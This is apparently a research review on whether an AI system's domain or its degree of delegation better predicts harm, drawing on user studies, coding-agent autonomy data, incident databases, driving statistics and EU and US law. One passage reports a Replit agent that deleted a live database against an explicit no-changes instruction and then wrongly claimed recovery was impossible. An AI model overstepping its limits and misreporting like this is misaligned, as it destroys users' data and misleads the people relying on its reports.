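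When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate model 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn to prefer the accurate model, and the one that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. Feedback more than halved the influence of the wrong advice, even though the division of work between person and model was the same in both conditions.

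Participants relied heavily on language models from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In one of the experiments, they trusted language models more than human advisers (83 versus 65 per cent). In the studies of physicians and civil servants, by contrast, participants treated advice from people and machines much the same. One possible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues used live conversations, which persuaded people far more than a bare statement of the model's answer.

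A wrong answer can also keep users from recognizing that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The experiment used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a model that is usually right. A person who is unsure about chest pain might call a doctor, but a confident answer could prevent that call even without explicitly advising against it.

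*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when it gave poor reasons. Current models rarely argue badly, however, and this selectiveness does not protect users against a well-argued mistake.

Following advice that one can't check may still be better than the alternative. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns recommended in standard economic models. The AI handled sudden losses of income less well. For someone with no financial adviser, an unchecked recommendation that is usually right could easily reduce harm.

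Domain also affects harm because users in some fields find out sooner than others whether a model was right. A person who stays home with chest pain that fades may never learn whether that was safe. Someone who asks for a legal argument may wait a year for the court's ruling. Programmers often learn within seconds that code does not run, so they can adjust their trust in a model much faster.

### How people supervise coding agents

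Agents are most common in programming, where feedback is quick. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without it. In Feng's terms, users can move from approver towards observer within the same product.

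Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

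Anthropic interprets this as a change in the method of oversight, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to do the next step themselves. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns. Calculating the share of mistakes that users catch would also require knowing how many turns contained one. The interruption rate also leaves out any errors that new users caught by refusing permission.

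People supervised agents less on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve one at a time. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those pauses help only if the agent stops at the right moments, which Anthropic did not establish.

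The median turn, a period of unsupervised work, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR, an independent research organization, had estimated that the strongest Claude model of the time could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Turn length and human task time are different measures, but Anthropic concludes that users were delegating less than the model could handle.

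Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions on how to build it. Describing delegation with a single level would hide this split. The split resembles the one Parasuraman and colleagues described, with execution far more automated than the choice of goal.

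The users who handed over the most work in each message also got the best results. The table compares users by how well they seemed to understand the task, based on a model's rating of the session. A verified success required evidence such as a passed test.

| User's expertise in the task | Actions by the agent per message | Sessions ending in verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | About 5 | 15% |
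| Intermediate to expert | About 12 for experts | 28–33% |

The comparison of success rates accounts for the kind of task, its estimated value and whether the user worked in software, but it does not show that delegating more causes success. Experts probably give clearer instructions and notice mistakes sooner, so the agent can safely do more before they need to check its work again. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

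People in every large occupational group succeeded about as often as software engineers, so knowledge of the problem mattered more than a programming background. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can spot a wrong total without reading the code. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had a similar advantage over the Michigan examiners.

In these studies, one company, Anthropic, examined its own product. A failed coding session usually wastes time without harming anyone. Anthropic also could not observe whether people used the code afterwards, and software that passes its tests can still contain a fault that hurts someone months later.

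### Risk and autonomy across uses

Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, to see what agents do outside its own coding product. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk (how much damage could result if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent was working). Anthropic then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. The table shows some of the groups it singled out for high risk or high autonomy.

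| Actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Among these groups, those with higher risk mostly had lower autonomy. Srivastava and Sah would expect this if firms kept people closer to high-stakes decisions. But these groups come from the tops of two separate lists, and selecting them that way tends to produce this pattern. Across all the groups, only a few combined high risk with high autonomy. The clearest example involved security-related actions, which Anthropic suspects were mostly tests.

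If the pattern is real, highly autonomous agents would look safe in harm records partly because people use them to send reminders, much as autonomous medical systems may look safe because only well-tested ones work alone. Domain labels would also mislead, since cryptocurrency trading, a financial activity, got a lower risk rating than web maintenance, perhaps because some of the trades were simulated.

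About 80 per cent of the actions were by agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, and 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions. A model rated each action in isolation, so the ratings may miss a customer's later review or a danger that only appears when several harmless actions combine. The ratings are also estimates of what could go wrong, and Anthropic had no record of the actual outcomes.

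### When the system acts

The Ars Technica article *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* describes two accidents from July 2025. In one, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back.

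In the other case, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file into a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

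Gupta's agent was wrong about whether a folder existed, a factual mistake that a chatbot might also make. If a chatbot had given him the same commands to type, he could have noticed the error message after the first one. The agent ran the whole sequence before he could assess it. When an agent acts without approval, how often its user catches mistakes matters less than whether something else, such as a permission setting or a backup, prevents the damage.

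Even a reviewer who is present and alert is less useful when an agent acts quickly. Claude Code took about 10 actions per user message, and sometimes more than 100. A user who reads the log afterwards can still correct bad code, but cannot prevent a deletion.

The main difference between the two accidents was whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin's agent caused the larger loss, but he recovered the data from a copy. Gupta had far less at stake but could not recover his files. Neither the application domain nor the agent's autonomy level would have predicted this difference, because it depended on how the storage was set up.

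A long task can include an irreversible action even if such actions are rare. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, or roughly 40 actions. If each action had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, about 27 per cent of sessions would include at least one. This figure is only illustrative, because the 0.8 per cent comes from other companies' agents and irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain uses. Most irreversible actions would also be harmless, since the category includes sending an ordinary e-mail to a customer.

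An agent's access determines the most damage it can do. Lemkin had told the agent to leave everything alone, so in principle it needed consent to act. But it could still change the live database, so the restriction depended on the agent following his instruction. Replit responded by separating testing databases from live ones. This kind of barrier works even if the agent misinterprets its instructions or the user is not paying attention.

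The application domain had almost no bearing on how either accident happened. One agent was working on a business directory and the other on somebody's personal files, and a list of high-risk uses would include neither. The same faulty command could delete a school's timetable or a clinic's patient records. The domain would greatly affect how badly people suffered from the loss, but a coding agent's developer usually can't know which of these systems a customer will connect it to.

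## Incident databases and crash statistics

The public learned of the two accidents with coding agents from press reports. Several organizations collect such reports in databases, some of which now hold thousands of incidents. If every record gave the system's application domain, its degree of delegation and the harm it caused, researchers could try to compare directly how well domain and delegation predict harm.

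### Autonomy and sector in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have coded some of them by sector and by autonomy. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page defines three levels, numbered from the most autonomous down:

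- Level 1: the system operates independently, and nobody oversees it at the time.
- Level 2: the system decides or acts while a person watches and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system makes a suggestion, and a person actively chooses to go ahead with it.

The AI Incident Database has a field for the level of automation, but it covers only a minority of incidents. The field is part of the database's CSET codes, which 214 of more than 750 incidents had by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Srivastava and Sah write that most incident taxonomies lack such a field, but they wrongly include this database's among them.

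Two annotators code each incident independently. They also judge whether it meets CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and harm to somebody or something. The table compares these judgements across some of the sectors.

| Sector | Incidents coded | Met the definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 (75%) |
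| Information and communication | 82 | 59 (72%) |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Education | 15 | 6 (40%) |

Police software's share of the reported incidents is about twice that of medical software. This doesn't show that it is twice as harmful, because the percentages don't account for how many police or medical systems work without incident. The numbers are also small enough that two or three cases could change the ranking.

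Anyone can download the database and make the same table for autonomy, with the same weakness. The three autonomy levels are also too coarse for many relevant comparisons. A credit score that an officer may ignore and a chatbot's advice to rest both belong at level 3, because a person chooses whether to act on them. Cigna's system, whose refusals doctors signed in 1.2 seconds, would formally be at level 3, but an annotator who knew how little time the doctors took might choose level 1. Press reports often leave out such details. Paeth and colleagues found that annotators' judgements varied even after CSET had refined its definitions several times.

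A newer dataset comes closer to recording effective delegation. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository. They coded autonomy by the role people actually held when the agent failed. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead between the points where the user was involved. Reports seldom described approval requirements or background activity well enough to support finer levels. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

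Wang and colleagues classed 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, and they draw no conclusion from the difference. Low-autonomy systems may simply have more users. They also excluded cases without a failure or harm, so the dataset cannot show how often either kind of system goes wrong.

The researchers found all 12 types of failure at both levels of autonomy, but some of the high-autonomy incidents hurt people who had never used the agent or involved actions that nobody could undo. This fits the idea that delegation affects what happens after an error, though the researchers chose the incidents from those the press had covered.

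### The AI Act's classes in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records in several ways, including by risk level under the AI Act. According to the tracker, 26 per cent of reported incidents would be high-risk and 5 per cent would involve prohibited uses. More than two-thirds fall outside the Act's two strictest classes, which looks like a serious failure of domain-based classification.

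However, about half of the incidents were intentional. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, and fraud accounts for most of the incidents that the tracker attributes to malicious actors. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that malicious actors accounted for 567 of 1,498 incidents (38 per cent) as of June 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into a larger set of 9,001 incidents, and malicious actors accounted for 43 per cent of them.

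Neither the degree of delegation nor the application domain was meant to predict harm from misuse. Someone who uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner picks the victim, writes the script and makes the call, which leaves little judgment to the software. Voice cloning is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If researchers left misuse in the data, systems with little delegated judgment would look dangerous for reasons unrelated to delegation.

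Leaving misuse out could change the result in either direction. High-risk incidents would make up about 52 per cent of unintentional incidents if none of them were intentional, and zero per cent if all of them were. The intentional share of incidents has also grown every year since 2021, while the share that the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen.

The labels add further uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the language model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that some errors remain and the patterns should be treated as indicative. The AI Act's classes are probably among the harder labels to assign, because they depend on the provider's intended purpose, which a news story about an accident may not mention.

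Even perfect labels would not show whether the Act's high-risk class predicts harm without data on how much of all AI use falls into the class. If high-risk systems account for 5 per cent of use and 26 per cent of incidents, they produce reported incidents about 6.7 times as often per use as other systems, which could support the domain criterion. If they account for 40 per cent of use and the same 26 per cent of incidents, they produce them about half as often, which could undermine it.

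### Counts without a denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. Only the last measures danger, and to isolate it the researchers estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support.

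| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by 45% |

The number of records grew sixfold while the estimated rate fell by almost half. A regulator who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous. The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for its users and models to every other company's chatbots. Allowing for such uncertainty, they estimated a probability of about 59 per cent that use rose while the rate fell, and about 10 per cent that both rose. In the remaining cases,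 the trends were too flat to classify.

Press coverage also affects which incidents enter a database. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, each with between 1 and 58 reports, and warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. The news covers a driverless car hitting a pedestrian but usually not a loan officer following a faulty score for years. This bias could easily make highly automated systems look worse than they are.

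Company filings leave out most incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies make to the securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The filings exist to inform investors, so companies have no reason to include a harm that costs them little.

The way editors group events into incidents biases the counts in the other direction. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected tens of thousands of parents. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to choose between one entry for the whole affair and one for each family. Editors can combine an automated system's errors into one record because they often share a cause, whereas a thousand unrelated mistakes by caseworkers would count as a thousand incidents if they were reported.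 Counting records therefore understates the harm from automated systems whose errors affect many people.

Severity is often a guess as well. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by type of harm and assumed the worst case when reports did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to list possible harms, but testing whether delegation predicts harm requires knowing which harms happened.

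### Autonomy and the way incidents become public

In one dataset, harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. It separates cases in which somebody suffered a real consequence from those in which researchers only demonstrated that harm was possible. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system had itself acted. The table combines two of the paper's results for these records. "Field events" are attacks or attempted attacks outside research, and failures that no attacker caused.

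| Autonomy | Records | Share that were field events | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Acts only with approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The share of records with real harm is almost seven times as high for fully autonomous systems as for assistants, but it closely follows the share of records that describe field events. The other records are reports of weaknesses from security researchers and software companies, usually made before anyone has exploited them, and only 3 of those 242 involved real harm. Most of what the public knows about assistants comes from such reports. Among field events alone, 6 of 7 involving assistants caused harm, compared with 30 of 33 involving fully autonomous systems.

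Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the harm shares in the full catalogue as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were then 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, from the least to the most autonomous, so the steep rise disappeared. These figures are fragile because the group that acts only with approval contains very few field events. The registry also doesn't record how many times each kind of agent ran without trouble, so autonomy may still make a difference.

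The same distortion can affect comparisons between domains. If security researchers mainly test office assistants and coding tools, incident databases will collect many harmless demonstrations from those fields, but will include the fields researchers neglect only when something goes wrong.

### Designs for a decisive test

Srivastava and Sah describe the data they would need to test their formula's main prediction, that more automation makes harm more likely. They want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 with low automation. They calculate that this sample would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a threefold difference. Experts would code the level of automation, and their agreement would need to reach a kappa above 0.75. The data would also include the size of each loss and the number of deployments the incidents came from.

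Wang and colleagues' dataset exceeds the numerical targets, with 695 incidents, 453 of them at low autonomy, and a kappa of 0.95. But it can't be used to test the prediction, because it contains only failures and has no denominator. Collecting more incidents from the press would not help. Organizations that use AI would have to share their own logs, including near misses, which are errors someone caught before they did damage. Researchers could then calculate a catch rate, if the organization had also found the errors that got through.

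Better data would not solve the problem that organizations choose what to automate. Changes in the law could help if they took effect at different times in different places. Suppose one state starts requiring a caseworker to approve every finding of benefit fraud, and wrongful findings fall from 40 to 25 per 1,000 claims. In a neighbouring state without the rule, they fall from 38 to 33. The rule's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, or 10 fewer wrongful findings per 1,000 claims. This estimate is valid only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the rule.

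Review thresholds can also be used for comparison. If a lender's staff review only applications for more than $10,000, those for $9,900 and $10,100 should be much alike except for the review. The method fails if applicants ask for slightly less to avoid review. Srivastava and Sah also suggest using the AI Act's tiers this way, but the Act sorts systems by listed use instead of a numerical score, so it has no cut-off that systems could fall just above or below.

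Both designs measure the effect of changing how much judgment is officially delegated to the model. If caseworkers approved every finding without reading it, a researcher might wrongly conclude that delegation does not matter, unless the study also planted known errors to test whether caseworkers caught them.

Researchers would also have to test how far unreported harm could explain a result. Suppose records show harm from 6 per cent of highly automated systems and 2 per cent of the others. If the press reported every harm from the highly automated systems but only a third of the harms from the others, the true rate would be 6 per cent for both. Researchers could also calculate the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a difference completely. For a threefold difference in harm, the factor would have to multiply the likelihoods of both high automation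 and harm by about 5.4. Testing budgets or the size of the organization might have such an effect in some industries.

These designs would establish whether delegation causes harm, but a regulator who must sort systems needs to know whether domain or delegation predicts harm better. Researchers could sample systems in use across several domains, record each system's domain and delegation in advance, and count the harms over the next two years. They could then check which criterion had ranked the systems by harm more accurately. This would not require random assignment, since a criterion can predict harm without causing it. But a ranking by delegation might stop predicting harm once it became law, because developers could change how much they delegate to get into a lower class.

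### Crashes per mile

Driving comes closer to meeting these requirements than any other field. The SAE levels specify whether the person or the system should be driving, and operators of driverless fleets know how far their cars travel. Mengesha and colleagues report 537 incidents involving automated driving in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles because the distance driven more than tripled. As with the chatbots, the count and the rate moved in opposite directions. The rate may also have fallen partly because in June 2025 the US road safety agency stopped requiring reports of the most minor crashes.

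A comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to use the same kinds of crash on similar roads. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published such a comparison in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo was evaluating its own product, and serious crashes were so rare that the exact reduction is very uncertain.

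Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, has no comparable record of success. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence in 2024 that such systems prevent crashes. It contrasted them with simpler features such as automatic emergency braking, which do prevent crashes.

On this evidence, harm does not rise steadily with delegation. Driverless cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, while partial automation has shown no clear benefit. The pattern resembles the low catch rates for rare errors in other fields, since a driver who supervises a system that seldom fails gets little practice at noticing when it does. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, Autopilot did not detect a truck crossing the car's path. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes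 of that trip.

Autopilot is a level 2 system under the SAE definitions, but Wang and colleagues use the same case as an example of high autonomy because they coded what people were doing when the system failed. On the CSET scale, the case would be level 2 if the driver was watching and level 1 if he was not. A study that used the SAE level would classify this death under partial automation, while one that coded effective delegation might classify it under nearly full automation.

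It is hard to establish that harm peaks where a person must supervise. Harm would peak there only if partial automation caused more crashes than unassisted driving, and the lack of a proven benefit is weak evidence of that. Car makers in the United States must report certain crashes involving partial automation, but not the miles driven with it switched on. Without those miles, nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate for the feature.

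The two kinds of system also work in different conditions. Driverless taxis keep to mapped areas, and their operators maintain the cars and can withdraw them in bad weather. Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile but happen at higher speeds. Drivers can also take over just before a crash, which makes the crash harder to attribute. The software differs too, and a company removes the human driver only after extensive testing. Driverless cars may be safer because their makers reduced the failure rate before removing the driver, much as the autonomous retinal system had to pass a trial before it could work without a specialist.

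Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. The 2025 figures imply about 190 million miles of automated driving. US road crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about 2 deaths over that distance on average. If automated cars were just as dangerous, they would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of a year with no deaths.

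## How existing laws combine domain and delegation

Few fields have records comparable to the mileage records of driverless taxis, so legislators have had to regulate AI without knowing whether domain or delegation predicts harm better, and most have used both. Even the AI Act, the best-known domain-based classification, exempts some systems because they contribute too little to a decision to affect it.

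### Exemptions for small tasks in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a stand-alone system can be high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use, so domain comes first. The third paragraph of the Act's classification rules (European Commission, *Article 6*) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any of four conditions, which the table illustrates with examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026.

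| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converting scanned visa documents into text and filing them in fixed folders | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the officer |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
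| Preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide the case |

All four conditions concern the division of work. To judge whether a task is preparatory, the European Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgment, whatever the field. Providing general information can count as preparatory, but not evaluating the case. In terms of the stages of automation, software for a listed use can gather and arrange information without being high-risk, but it is usually high-risk if it analyses the case or proposes an action.

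Onnasch and her colleagues suggested a boundary between analysis and the choice of action, one stage later than this one. The evidence for a sharp change in harm at either point is weak. Breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the software had not marked, so even a system that only directs attention can lead people into error. The Commission partly allows for this by denying the procedural exemption to software that hides documents or ranks them by merit.

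A provider needs to meet only one condition for an exemption and does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain. One of its examples is software that detects incomplete forms so that they can be returned to the applicant. If such software wrongly rejects a benefit claim and the applicant misses the deadline, they could lose the benefit before any official has assessed the claim. In Michigan, too, failing to reply was enough to produce a finding of fraud.

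Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or finances. Credit scoring systems do this, so they remain high-risk even if the loan officer gives the score almost no weight. The rule also applies when the person profiled is not the subject of the decision. Software that detects deviations from a company's past hiring decisions might otherwise qualify, but the Commission would refuse the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

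Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act so that providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for claiming the exemption when they register. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers using the database will find it harder to judge whether a claim is sound.

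The European Commission must delete one of these conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. It can also add or modify conditions based on evidence that some systems are harmless. A trial in which officials missed many more errors after using a supposedly preparatory tool could therefore influence the law.

### Split systems, agents and general-purpose chatbots

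Exemptions for small tasks give providers a reason to divide a system into small parts. Suppose a hiring system has one module that extracts qualifications from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that ranks the applicants. The first might be exempt as a narrow procedural task if a company sold it separately. Under the draft guidelines, the three modules count as a single high-risk system if their joint output materially influences who gets the job. The law firm Freshfields describes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

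The European Commission applies the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. This is sensible, because each action might look trivial even though the whole sequence determines the outcome. But the system's purpose still comes first, so agents without a listed use, such as the two that deleted their users' data, stay outside the high-risk class however freely they act.

General-purpose assistants may be classed as high-risk more easily than their makers expect. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The chatbot that advised rest for chest pain could therefore become high-risk because its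 maker had not ruled out using it to screen job applicants, regardless of how many people follow its medical advice.

A customer can also change a system's class. For example, an employer who turns an ordinary assistant into a tool for screening applicants takes on the legal duties of a provider. This closes part of the gap that general-purpose systems create, but only for organizations that adopt a listed use. It doesn't cover individuals who ask for advice at home.

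The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that the draft's direction will shape how national authorities interpret the classification rules from 2027.

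The July amendments postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Only one of the harmonized standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It will therefore be years before anyone can compare harm from exempt systems with harm from high-risk ones.

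For AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, the amendments put the consequences of failure ahead of the degree of automation. Under the new rule, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that serves only automation or convenience, with no safety aspect, is not a safety component. Software whose failure would endanger health or safety is always a safety component, so a provider can't avoid the rule by describing a dangerous function as a convenience.

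### Decisions that a machine makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from delegation instead. Article 22 gives people the right, in any field, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can automate its refusals if this is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or explicitly consented to by the applicant, but it must provide safeguards, which usually include a right to human intervention.

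For a decision to fall outside Article 22, Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change it. Their guidelines on automated decisions reject a literal reading of the word "solely", which would let a lender avoid the article by having an employee click a button, and warn companies against fabricating human involvement. A court that applies the oversight standard has to establish effective delegation, so the result depends on what it can find out about the reviewers' work.

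A dispute between Uber and several drivers depended on evidence of human involvement. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that employees had made the decisions. An Amsterdam court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was more than symbolic. It makes sense to expect the company to prove this, since drivers have no access to records of what the reviewers did.

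Credit scoring raises a different problem, because the company that calculates the score does not grant the loan. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked the agency for details of the data behind her score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score did not count as a decision, the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have made a decision to explain.

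Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends on how lenders use it. The loan officer in the opening comparison weighs the score and may ignore it, so that score is probably not a decision under Article 22. If the bank's officers refused everyone with a low score, the same score would be a decision. The AI Act classifies the scoring software as high-risk in both cases.

The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That suggests heavy reliance but doesn't prove it, since loan officers who judged applications independently would also agree with an accurate score in most cases. In response to the ruling, SCHUFA reported that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. An outsider would need the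 lenders' records to check this.

Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that define delegation more precisely but restrict it less. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organization must consider how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. Approving every case unread would presumably not count. Organizations can now fully automate significant decisions using most kinds of personal data, provided they inform the person and allow them to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

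One set of rules from California's privacy regulator applies only to decisions that are in a listed domain and largely delegated to technology. The rules, which received final approval in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A decision with human involvement falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

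Cigna's doctors would be unlikely to meet these requirements, because they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is hardly enough time to analyse it. Michigan's investigators, however, could have met all three requirements and still confirmed false accusations, because they had to apply the same wage-averaging rule as the software.

An earlier draft of California's privacy rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. The regulator dropped that provision, so the final rules leave out many scores that a person reads before deciding. The state's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, do cover systems that only facilitate a human decision. A tool that ranks CVs for a recruiter can therefore fall under the employment rules but not the privacy rules.

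Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, resembled the AI Act more closely. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions in eight fields, including lending, employment and health care. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome, so a score that a loan officer reads would usually have qualified. The law exempted narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns in past decisions. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, giving lawmakers another session to revise it.

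### Grids that combine stakes and delegation

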